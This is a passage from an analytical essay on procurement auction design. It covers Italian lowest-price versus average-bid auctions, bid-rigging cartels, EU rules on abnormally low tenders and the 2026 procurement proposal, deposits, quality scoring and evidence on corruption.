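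The wait is itself a weak stand-in. The Municipality's average wait fell from 147 days to 121, and the estimated rise is only relative to authorities whose waits fell faster. Across the whole dataset, the wait is almost uncorrelated with overruns or delays.

Checking bids costs money. An engineer costs an Italian authority about 165 euros a day, so two engineers working for 58 extra days would cost about 19,000 euros. Decarolis estimates that the saving per contract, after overruns, is between 80,000 and 100,000 euros, which would easily cover the engineers. If a rejected firm sues, the authority also has legal costs. The largest cost may come from weaker competition, since firms that expect a check offer smaller discounts.

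An authority that runs only a few auctions a year can't spread the cost of its own engineers and lawyers over many contracts. Between November 2008 and May 2011, the law forced authorities to award contracts above 1 million euros by lowest price. Authorities that had resisted this until then took 113 days on average to award such contracts, compared with 30 under the average-bid rule. Those that had switched voluntarily took 70 days, compared with 21. Small authorities complained that they lacked the staff, Milan worried about finishing its works in time for the 2015 World Expo, and the government brought back the average-bid rule. Decarolis suggests that a county or regional office could check bids for everyone.

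American evidence also suggests that the value of checks depends on who carries them out. Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2018), in *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?*, studied a 2010 change that exempted more federal service contracts from official paperwork such as cost certification and surveillance of the work. Delays improved by 7.2% and costs by 5.3% on the exempted contracts. They found no significant effect at the more competent contracting offices.

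### The cartels behind the old prices

The bid-rigging case that led Turin to change its rule involved about 95 firms accused of forming eight cartels. An average-bid auction is easy to rig because a group of firms can submit many bids to pull the average up or down, while one member places its bid where the winning discount will fall. Some firms set up extra companies to bid more than once.

These cartels make the Turin result harder to interpret, because they were partly responsible for the old discount of 18%. The study measured the effect of replacing a rigged average-bid auction, and replacing an honest one might have a different effect. The comparison authorities probably had cartels too, since several of the accused firms bid all over the country, which makes the comparison fairer. When Decarolis kept only authorities whose old discounts were close to Turin's, the estimated rise in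 the discount was larger, at 15–16% in the Municipality and between 12% and 16.5% in the County.

The prosecution is a more serious problem because it happened in Turin at about the same time as the switch. A criminal case against so many of the firms that bid there could change who bids and how, whatever the award rule. The estimated effect of lowest-price award includes any such change.

After the switch, the average number of bids in the Municipality's auctions fell from 60 to fewer than eight. Branzoli and Decarolis (2015), in *Entry and Subcontracting in Public Procurement Auctions*, estimate that the switch removed at least half of the bidders, more than doubled the chance that a joint venture won, and cut subcontracting by between a half and two thirds. Some of the missing bidders must have been companies that existed only to influence the average. So competition became fiercer even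 though the number of bids fell, and Turin can't be used to test what the explanations predict about more bidders.

### Why Turin does not reveal the cause

The Turin evidence shows a trade-off between price and performance but not its cause, because the change of rule affected both the kind of firm that won and the money it had to work with. Under the old rule, a nearly random firm built the road at 18% below the reserve price, while under the new one the lowest acceptable bidder built it at 31% below.

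Every explanation in the table can account for worse results after such a change. The winner might be an incapable firm that bid low because low bids win, a nearly insolvent firm gambling on good ground conditions, or a slow and careless builder. It might also have made the most optimistic forecast, or planned its claims from the start. Decarolis acknowledges this, and leaves it to researchers with better data on the bidders to distinguish between adverse selection, moral hazard and the winner's curse.

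In the 2018 paper's main sample of 1,013 lowest-price contracts, the average reserve price was 394,000 euros, the winning price was 266,000 and the final price was 389,000. Decarolis notes that renegotiation typically brought the price back close to the reserve price. These overruns came to 31% of the reserve price, compared with 14% in the Municipality of Turin after its switch. Neither paper explains the difference. The later sample covers smaller contracts and more years.

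One would expect a recovery that complete if firms bid low and counted on claims. But some of the money must have paid for extra work, and a firm that had bid too low by mistake would have pursued claims just as hard.

No contractor in that sample defaulted, which seems to count against the view that low bidders have little to lose, but a contractor close to failure may get a higher price just by threatening to default. The usual punishment for default is a year's exclusion from that authority's auctions, which hurts a distant firm less than a local one, and a firm with little capital has less to lose in damages. If the threat of default drove renegotiation, distant firms and poorly capitalised firms should have won larger price increases, but Decarolis found no sign that they did. The engineers' checks may already have kept the riskiest firms out, so the result is weak evidence about auctions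 without such checks.

### What the average-bid rule throws away

If low bids came only from reckless or mistaken firms, an authority would lose nothing by ignoring them. To estimate the actual loss, Decarolis (2018) inferred firms' costs from their bids in lowest-price auctions, then simulated 1,000 lowest-price auctions with seven bidders each and 1,000 average-bid auctions with 73 bidders each. In the average-bid auctions, 30 of the bidders belonged to six cartels, as in the Turin court case.

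In about two thirds of the simulated auctions, the average-bid rule chose a firm with higher costs than the lowest-price winner. The chosen firm's costs were 16% higher on average. A fair draw among the same seven bidders would have chosen a higher-cost firm 86% of the time, at 43% higher cost. The cartels reduced the waste because, in the simulation, they always gave the work to their lowest-cost member.

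The two-thirds figure is more reliable than the 16%, because the method can estimate how much firms' private costs differ but can't determine the level of those costs, and any percentage depends on that level.

A more basic limitation is that the method infers a firm's cost from its bid. It assumes all bidders know their costs and none will default. If a firm bid low because it had overlooked the wet ground, the method would treat it as a low-cost builder and count rejecting it as waste. The simulation shows what the average-bid rule costs if low bids come from efficient firms, but it does not test that assumption.

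### Different firms or different behaviour

*Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) comes closer to separating the causes. It studies US defence contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000. Agencies must advertise a contract on a government website if they expect it to be worth more than $25,000, and the paper compares contracts on either side of that threshold. The lowest bid won in both cases, so unlike in Turin, only the amount of competition changed.

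Advertising a contract brought in about 60% more bids and lowered the price by 6%. It also made overruns 7% more likely and delays 8% more likely. These increases were concentrated in the most complex quarter of purchases, such as running a facility. There was no detectable increase in the rest, which included simple goods such as fuel and lumber.

Carril and colleagues tested whether advertising changed which firms won or made the same firms do worse. Among firms that had won several contracts, advertising raised the share of contracts with an overrun by 7.6 percentage points. When they compared each firm only with itself, the rise shrank to 2.2 points, which is not statistically different from zero, although the number of bids still went up by about two. They call this strong evidence of adverse selection, meaning that advertising brings in worse firms rather than making the same firm behave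 worse.

Calling the evidence strong overstates it. The margin of error around the 2.2 points reaches almost 8, so the same firms could account for the whole effect.

If the finding is right, it counts against the winner's curse, since a firm that doesn't correct for the curse should make worse mistakes in auctions it wins against more rivals. The evidence also doesn't support the view that low bidders have little to lose, because the winners of advertised contracts were less likely to be small businesses, though this is only a hint, since a large firm can be close to bankruptcy too. The remaining explanation is that some firms are consistently better than others at keeping to a price, but the evidence doesn't indicate why.

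Carril and colleagues also built a model of these auctions. They estimate that firms with lower building costs tend to have larger overruns, even among firms of the same type. On these contracts, then, a low bid suggests that more will be added to the bill later. But the model assumes that contractors pass every overrun on to the buyer and neither gain nor lose from it, so it can't test renegotiation for profit as an explanation.

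Performance bonds provide a test of the last column of the table, since they shift the risk of failure onto the contractor and its surety. Using data on individual firms, Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2018) showed that a change in which firms won was a key reason for the better results under bonding. This fits the bankruptcy model, but sureties consider more than a firm's finances, so bonds might work by screening for ability instead of assets.

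Some differences between firms are visible before the award. Iossa and Latour (2025) matched Italian public works to the legality scores that the national competition authority gives firms. Contractors with higher scores had shorter delays and lower extra costs. The scores may not cause the better results, but they suggest that a contracting authority could learn something about a bidder from sources other than its price.

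The best recent evidence for planned renegotiation comes from much larger contracts. *Contract Enforcement and Productive Efficiency* (Ryan 2020) studies auctions for India's largest power projects. Bidders can protect themselves against cost increases by linking their price to future costs, such as the price of coal. Renegotiation after cost increases was still widespread. Firms that decline this protection may be optimistic about coal prices, but they may also expect the buyer to renegotiate if costs rise.

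### Records that could settle the question

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to follow the same firms through many tenders, including those they lost. The main sample in Decarolis's 2018 paper contains only the winning bids, so it can't show whether a winner usually bids low or did so only once. A firm with low costs should bid low on most jobs of the same kind, while a firm that misjudges costs at random should bid low on some and high on others, and win mainly when it underestimates the cost.

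Researchers could use a firm's accounts at the time of each bid to test the view that low bidders have little to lose. The useful comparison is between the same firm's bids at different times, as in the defence study. If this view is right, a firm will bid lower when its assets shrink, even if its staff and machines stay the same. The other explanations give no reason to expect this, although a firm short of work might also cut its prices.

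Researchers might be able to use bids to distinguish a firm that planned to renegotiate from an honest firm that is losing money, which they can't do from claims alone. A firm that plans to renegotiate should bid lower when the authority is known to pay claims readily, while a firm that has made a mistake should bid the same regardless of the authority's reputation. Researchers would also need to know the cost of the extra work to calculate the profit on each claim.

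Profits on each job would then show how the bidders' plans turned out. Winners who lose money on average, even after all their claims, are probably making mistakes. Winners who earn an ordinary profit on contracts they signed below cost were probably counting on the claims. If the cheapest builders earn the most, the authority should inspect their roads a few years later, because shoddy work and efficient work look the same in the accounts.

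The records also need to include tenders that ended without a contract, because in the 2013 game the authorities facing the least capable firms may not sign one.

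## What the law lets an authority do with a suspiciously low bid

In the game, an authority that thinks a low bidder is probably incapable rejects the bid. A real authority in the European Union must first ask the firm about its price, and can reject the bid as too low only if the answer is unsatisfactory.

### Why suspicion is not enough

An answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2019) lists transparency and equal treatment among the principles behind the EU rules. Transparency means the authority announces in advance how it will choose a winner and then keeps to that method. Equal treatment means two firms offering the same work at the same price get the same answer, unless the authority can point to a relevant difference between them. These principles protect bidders from officials, who might favour a friend's firm if they could reject any other bid on a hunch.

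In the game, the authority can reject a low bid without any evidence against the particular bidder. For the road worth 105 million euros, it accepts a low bid only if it believes the bidder has at least a 0.5 probability of being capable. If only 40% of firms are capable and all firms bid low, it rejects every bid. Under EU law, a weak field of contractors is not evidence about a particular bidder, so the authority can't reject a firm just because most firms would fail, though it may be able to abandon the tender.

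### From suspicion to rejection

Article 69 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires an authority to ask a bidder to explain a price that appears abnormally low for the work. The article sets no percentage threshold for such a price. The bidder can point to its construction method, its technical solutions, unusually favourable conditions or the originality of what it offers. It can also show that it complies with labour and environmental law and with the rules on subcontractors, or disclose that it receives State aid (a government subsidy).

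The authority then consults the bidder and assesses the evidence. It may reject the bid only if the evidence does not satisfactorily account for the low price. It must reject the bid if the price is low because the bidder breaks environmental, social or labour law. If the price is low because of State aid, the authority can reject the bid for that reason alone only if the bidder fails to prove in time that the aid was lawful.

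According to the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells, the EU's Court of Justice has held that an authority must ask a bidder to explain an abnormally low price. But the authority has no express duty to reject the bid unless it is low because it breaches environmental, social or labour law. Otherwise, it can hire the firm even if the explanation is poor.

A losing bidder can also go to court over a rival's price. In the Veridos case, a firm that had lost a contract for identity documents argued that the winning tender was too low. The court confirmed that authorities must identify and investigate suspect tenders, according to Geldards' *ECJ hands down judgment on abnormally low tenders*.

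The UK copied Article 69 almost word for word into its 2015 regulations, under the heading *Abnormally low tenders*. The Procurement Act 2023 has since largely replaced them. Winder, Close and Thompson point out in *How should contracting authorities deal with abnormally low tenders?* that Veridos came after Brexit and does not bind English courts, whose own decisions had tended towards the opposite view. Fergus Harradence, then a senior official for construction, nevertheless warned that the government would reject unrealistically low bids unless the bidder had a plausible explanation, PBC Today reported. He preferred projects that "appear to cost more" at the start to asking the Treasury for more money later. The authority in the 2013 game has the same preference when the road is worth 120.

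### What a firm can prove

The explanation is a second message from the contractor, and an incapable firm has a strong reason to fake it. If the authority accepted any confident letter, the letter would be cheap talk and would add no information beyond the price. The explanation is informative if it must include evidence that a capable firm already has and an incapable one would struggle to get, such as a signed quotation from a quarry or records of what similar drainage cost on the firm's last three roads.

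Suppose 90% of capable firms and 30% of incapable ones can explain a low bid well enough to satisfy the authority's engineers. If every firm bids low, the authority's belief that a bidder is capable depends on whether its explanation satisfies the engineers and on the share of bidders who are capable.

| Share of firms that are capable | Belief after a good explanation | Belief after a poor explanation |
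|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.73 |

When 60% of firms are capable and the road is worth 105 million, it is in the authority's interest to hire the firms that explain their bids well and reject the rest, and the law allows it to do both. The authority earns 10.5 million per tender on average, compared with 5 million if it asked for no explanations and 15 million if it knew which firms were capable.

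In the weakest field, even a well-explained bid comes from a capable firm less than half the time, so the authority would rather hire nobody. If it must accept every bid with a satisfactory explanation, it loses 1.5 million per tender. In the strongest field, most poor explanations come from capable firms that are bad at paperwork, and the authority gains by hiring them, which the 2014 directive allows.

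How much an authority learns from an explanation also depends on why the bid is low. A firm that cuts corners can truthfully explain that its crews and materials are cheap, and the authority has no basis for rejecting the bid if the specification allows them. A firm with no assets can truthfully show that the road will cost 80 million if the ground is dry, but the authority also needs to know who will pay the extra cost if the ground is wet.

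The procedure probably works best on honest mistakes. A firm that has overlooked the wet ground may notice its mistake when it has to itemise its drainage costs. It can't raise its price after the deadline, but if it would have to bear the loss itself, it can deliberately give a poor answer so that the authority rejects its bid.

A firm that plans to recover its shortfall through claims has to hide the plan, so it must present its costs as lower than they are. If it explains in writing that it can drain the site for 3 million, it will find it harder to argue later that the same drainage was always going to cost 8 million. An authority that attaches the explanation to the contract therefore makes it riskier for the firm to give a false one.

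### When the authority has to say no

In the example with 60% capable firms, the check screens incapable firms but does not deter them from bidding low. For the road worth 105, an incapable firm earns nothing from an honest high bid but has a 30% chance of earning 10 million from a false low one. It will therefore bid low unless the false paperwork costs it more than 3 million.

A check can deter incapable firms from bidding low when the road is worth 120 and the authority is free to accept high bids. With two bidders and no check, an incapable firm won 20% of the time if it was honest and 70% if it bid low. If the authority rejects every low bid with a poor explanation and the rival bids truthfully, an incapable firm wins 26% of the time if it is honest and 22% if it bids low, so it does slightly better by being honest.

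But the authority has a reason to go back on this policy. If only capable firms bid low, then a low bidder with a poor explanation is also capable, and rejecting it gives up a road worth 40 million more than its price. An authority with a choice would hire the firm, and incapable firms, expecting this, would bid low again. The check deters them only if the authority has to reject bids with unsatisfactory explanations, just as its refusal of a high estimate was credible only with a law against high bids. Under this rule, the authority also rejects the one in ten capable low bidders that fail the check.

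EU law may soon require an authority to exclude a bidder whose evidence does not account for its low price. The European Commission has drafted a single regulation to replace the 2014 procurement directives, and the draft leaked in July 2026 together with the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*. Under the draft, the bidder would also have to show that its price is viable over the whole life of the contract, which comes closer to addressing who pays if the ground turns out to be wet.

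The draft is also more specific about when the authority must demand an explanation. It must do so if a price is significantly below the other tenders, the authority's own estimate, or the value of comparable past contracts, though the draft still sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". Comparing bids with one another would miss the pooling equilibrium, because when everyone bids low, no bid stands out. The authority's own estimate can reveal the problem. Past contracts can too, if the authority compares the bid with their final costs rather than the low prices at which it signed them.

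### Deposits that grow with the discount

An authority can avoid judging explanations by requiring a deposit that the firm loses if it can't finish the road for the price it bid. In the basic example, an incapable firm gains 10 million from being hired, so a deposit of 10 million, or 12.5% of the low price, is just enough to deter it.

The deposit, like the contractor's share of an overrun, has an upper limit. The limit is 40 million if bad ground causes an overrun on a quarter of capable firms' roads. Even a capable firm that always gets its deposit back loses the use of the money in the meantime, and at 5% interest, locking up 10 million for two years costs about 1 million.

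A flat deposit also burdens honest high bidders. A graduated deposit rises with the discount from the maximum price, so firms that offer larger discounts put more money at risk. If the maximum price is 110 million, a deposit of one third of the discount would require 10 million from a firm that bids 80 million and nothing from one that bids 110 million.

Italy tried larger deposits, which worked on the same principle, in the 1990s and then replaced them with the average-bid auction. In the later contracts that Decarolis studied, the guarantee was usually a letter of credit for 20% of the maximum price. In the example that would be 22 million, enough to deter an incapable firm if the authority collects it at least 46% of the time.

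Deposits work differently against firms with little to lose. A bankrupt firm loses all its assets whether or not the authority already holds some of them, so a deposit affects its bid only by requiring it to find the money up front. In the earlier example with an expected cost of 100 million, firms with assets of 0, 10 and 20 million bid 80, 90 and 100 million. Suppose the authority now requires a deposit equal to the difference between 100 million and the bid. The firm with no assets can't post a deposit, so it has to bid 100 million. The firm with 10 million can post exactly that much, so it still bids 90 million, wins, and goes bankrupt if the work goes badly.

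A steeper scale helps only a little. If the deposit were four times the discount, the firm with 10 million could bid no lower than 97.5, which would still beat the solvent firm's 100. The graduated deposit excludes the most desperate bidders, but a weak firm still wins the contract.

### Points for quality

An authority can also give price less weight, but the 2014 directive lets it award a contract on price alone without giving a reason, as Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) notes. *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026), by the environmental campaign group ECOS, puts the share of public contracts that go to the cheapest offer at more than 60%. The Commission's memorandum says only that such awards "remain prevalent". The share for large roads may well be lower, since Clifford Chance says that price-only awards have been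 more common in smaller procurements.

The Commission adopted its proposal on 9 September 2026. According to its press release, reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), quality would normally have to count for at least 30% of the score, or 50% in labour-intensive contracts. An authority could still use price alone if it explained how it would secure quality in another way, such as through minimum requirements.

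A 30% weight on quality may change fewer awards than it seems to. If the authority gives the lowest bidder all 70 price points and other bidders proportionately fewer, a lowest bid of 80 gets 70 points and a bid of 110 gets about 51. To win, the higher bidder must score about 19 points more on quality, nearly two thirds of the 30 available. With a 50% weight, it would need a lead of about 14 points out of 50.

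The points also have to measure a firm's ability to do the work. Acea in Rome based the score on inspections of past work, so a firm could not earn a good score through persuasion. If the authority scores a written plan instead, an incapable firm can hire someone to write a convincing one.

### What else the proposal would change

Some of the other changes would make low bids riskier. An authority can now typically require bidders to have an annual turnover of up to twice the contract's value. Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* reports that the proposal would cut that limit to half the contract's value. Authorities could also no longer require earlier public contracts, unless the job was complex enough to justify it. Both changes would help small firms and newcomers, including capable ones. They would also make it harder to keep out firms with little to lose, although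 turnover is a poor measure of assets, and the July draft still let authorities ask for a firm's accounts.

The rules on changing a contract after the award affect firms that count on claims. At present, if unforeseen or additional work makes a change necessary, its value generally can't exceed half the original contract's value without a new tender. The overrun of 50 million on a low bid of 80 million would break that limit if the authority paid for it in one change, but not if it made two changes of 25 million each. Under the proposal, the authority would only have to publish a notice before exceeding 50%. Changes of up to 15% would need no new procedure, so a firm that bid 87 million for a road costing 100 million could recover the whole shortfall within that margin if the authority agreed to pay. The July draft did forbid authorities to use changes to make up for a contractor's poor performance,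 and required them to record why each change was necessary.

On balance the proposal would tighten the rules on low bids before the award and loosen those on extra payments afterwards. The road transport organisation IRU (2026) welcomed it for strengthening the safeguards against abnormally low tenders. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to negotiate the text before it can become law, and 17 member states would prefer a directive, which leaves more to national law. The regulation would apply two years after entering into force, in 2029 at the earliest according to Clifford Chance.

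### The case against discretion

A corrupt official can abuse any tool that relies on judgment. An engineer can accept a friend's explanation for a low price and reject a stranger's, and a jury can give the friend's plan 28 points out of 30. Many governments favour awarding contracts to the lowest bidder because it leaves officials so little discretion.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Italy. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) combines records of over 200,000 procurement auctions from 2000 to 2016 with a confidential list of people whom the domestic security agency suspected of crimes. Firms with at least one owner or top employee whom the agency suspected of corruption won about 17% of public works contracts.

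Italy let officials choose which firms to invite to bid on contracts below a set value. That limit rose from 300,000 euros to 1 million by 2011, and the share of auctions run this way rose from under 20% before 2008 to nearly 80% by 2016. By the paper's estimate, the expansion increased the number of investigated winners by only 0.05%, which suggests that giving officials more discretion did little to increase corruption.

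Investigated firms were more likely to win two kinds of discretionary auction. Their chance of winning was 1.9 percentage points higher when officials invited fewer firms than the law required, and 1 point higher when officials scored bids on quality as well as price. Officials under suspicion chose one of these two kinds 2.9 points more often than other officials. But the two kinds made up only 6% of discretionary auctions, and they were less common in places where the agency suspected an official. Decarolis and colleagues think that higher levels of government restrict discretion where they expect abuse, and conclude that Italy uses too little discretion.

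The 1-point gap for quality scoring is the finding most relevant to the Commission's proposal. It is small and may not be due to corruption. Authorities tend to use scoring for complex jobs, which attract large firms, and large firms have more senior people who could come under suspicion. But the gap comes from auctions in which authorities chose to use scoring. The effect could be larger if every authority had to use it, including those that higher levels of government now prevent from using it.

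The study did not test queries about low prices. Officials have less freedom when they query a price than when they choose which firms to invite, because the firm can answer before the authority rejects its bid, and a losing rival can challenge the winner's price in court. But while an auditor can easily count the firms an official invited, it is much harder to establish afterwards whether an engineer should have believed a firm's account of its drainage costs.
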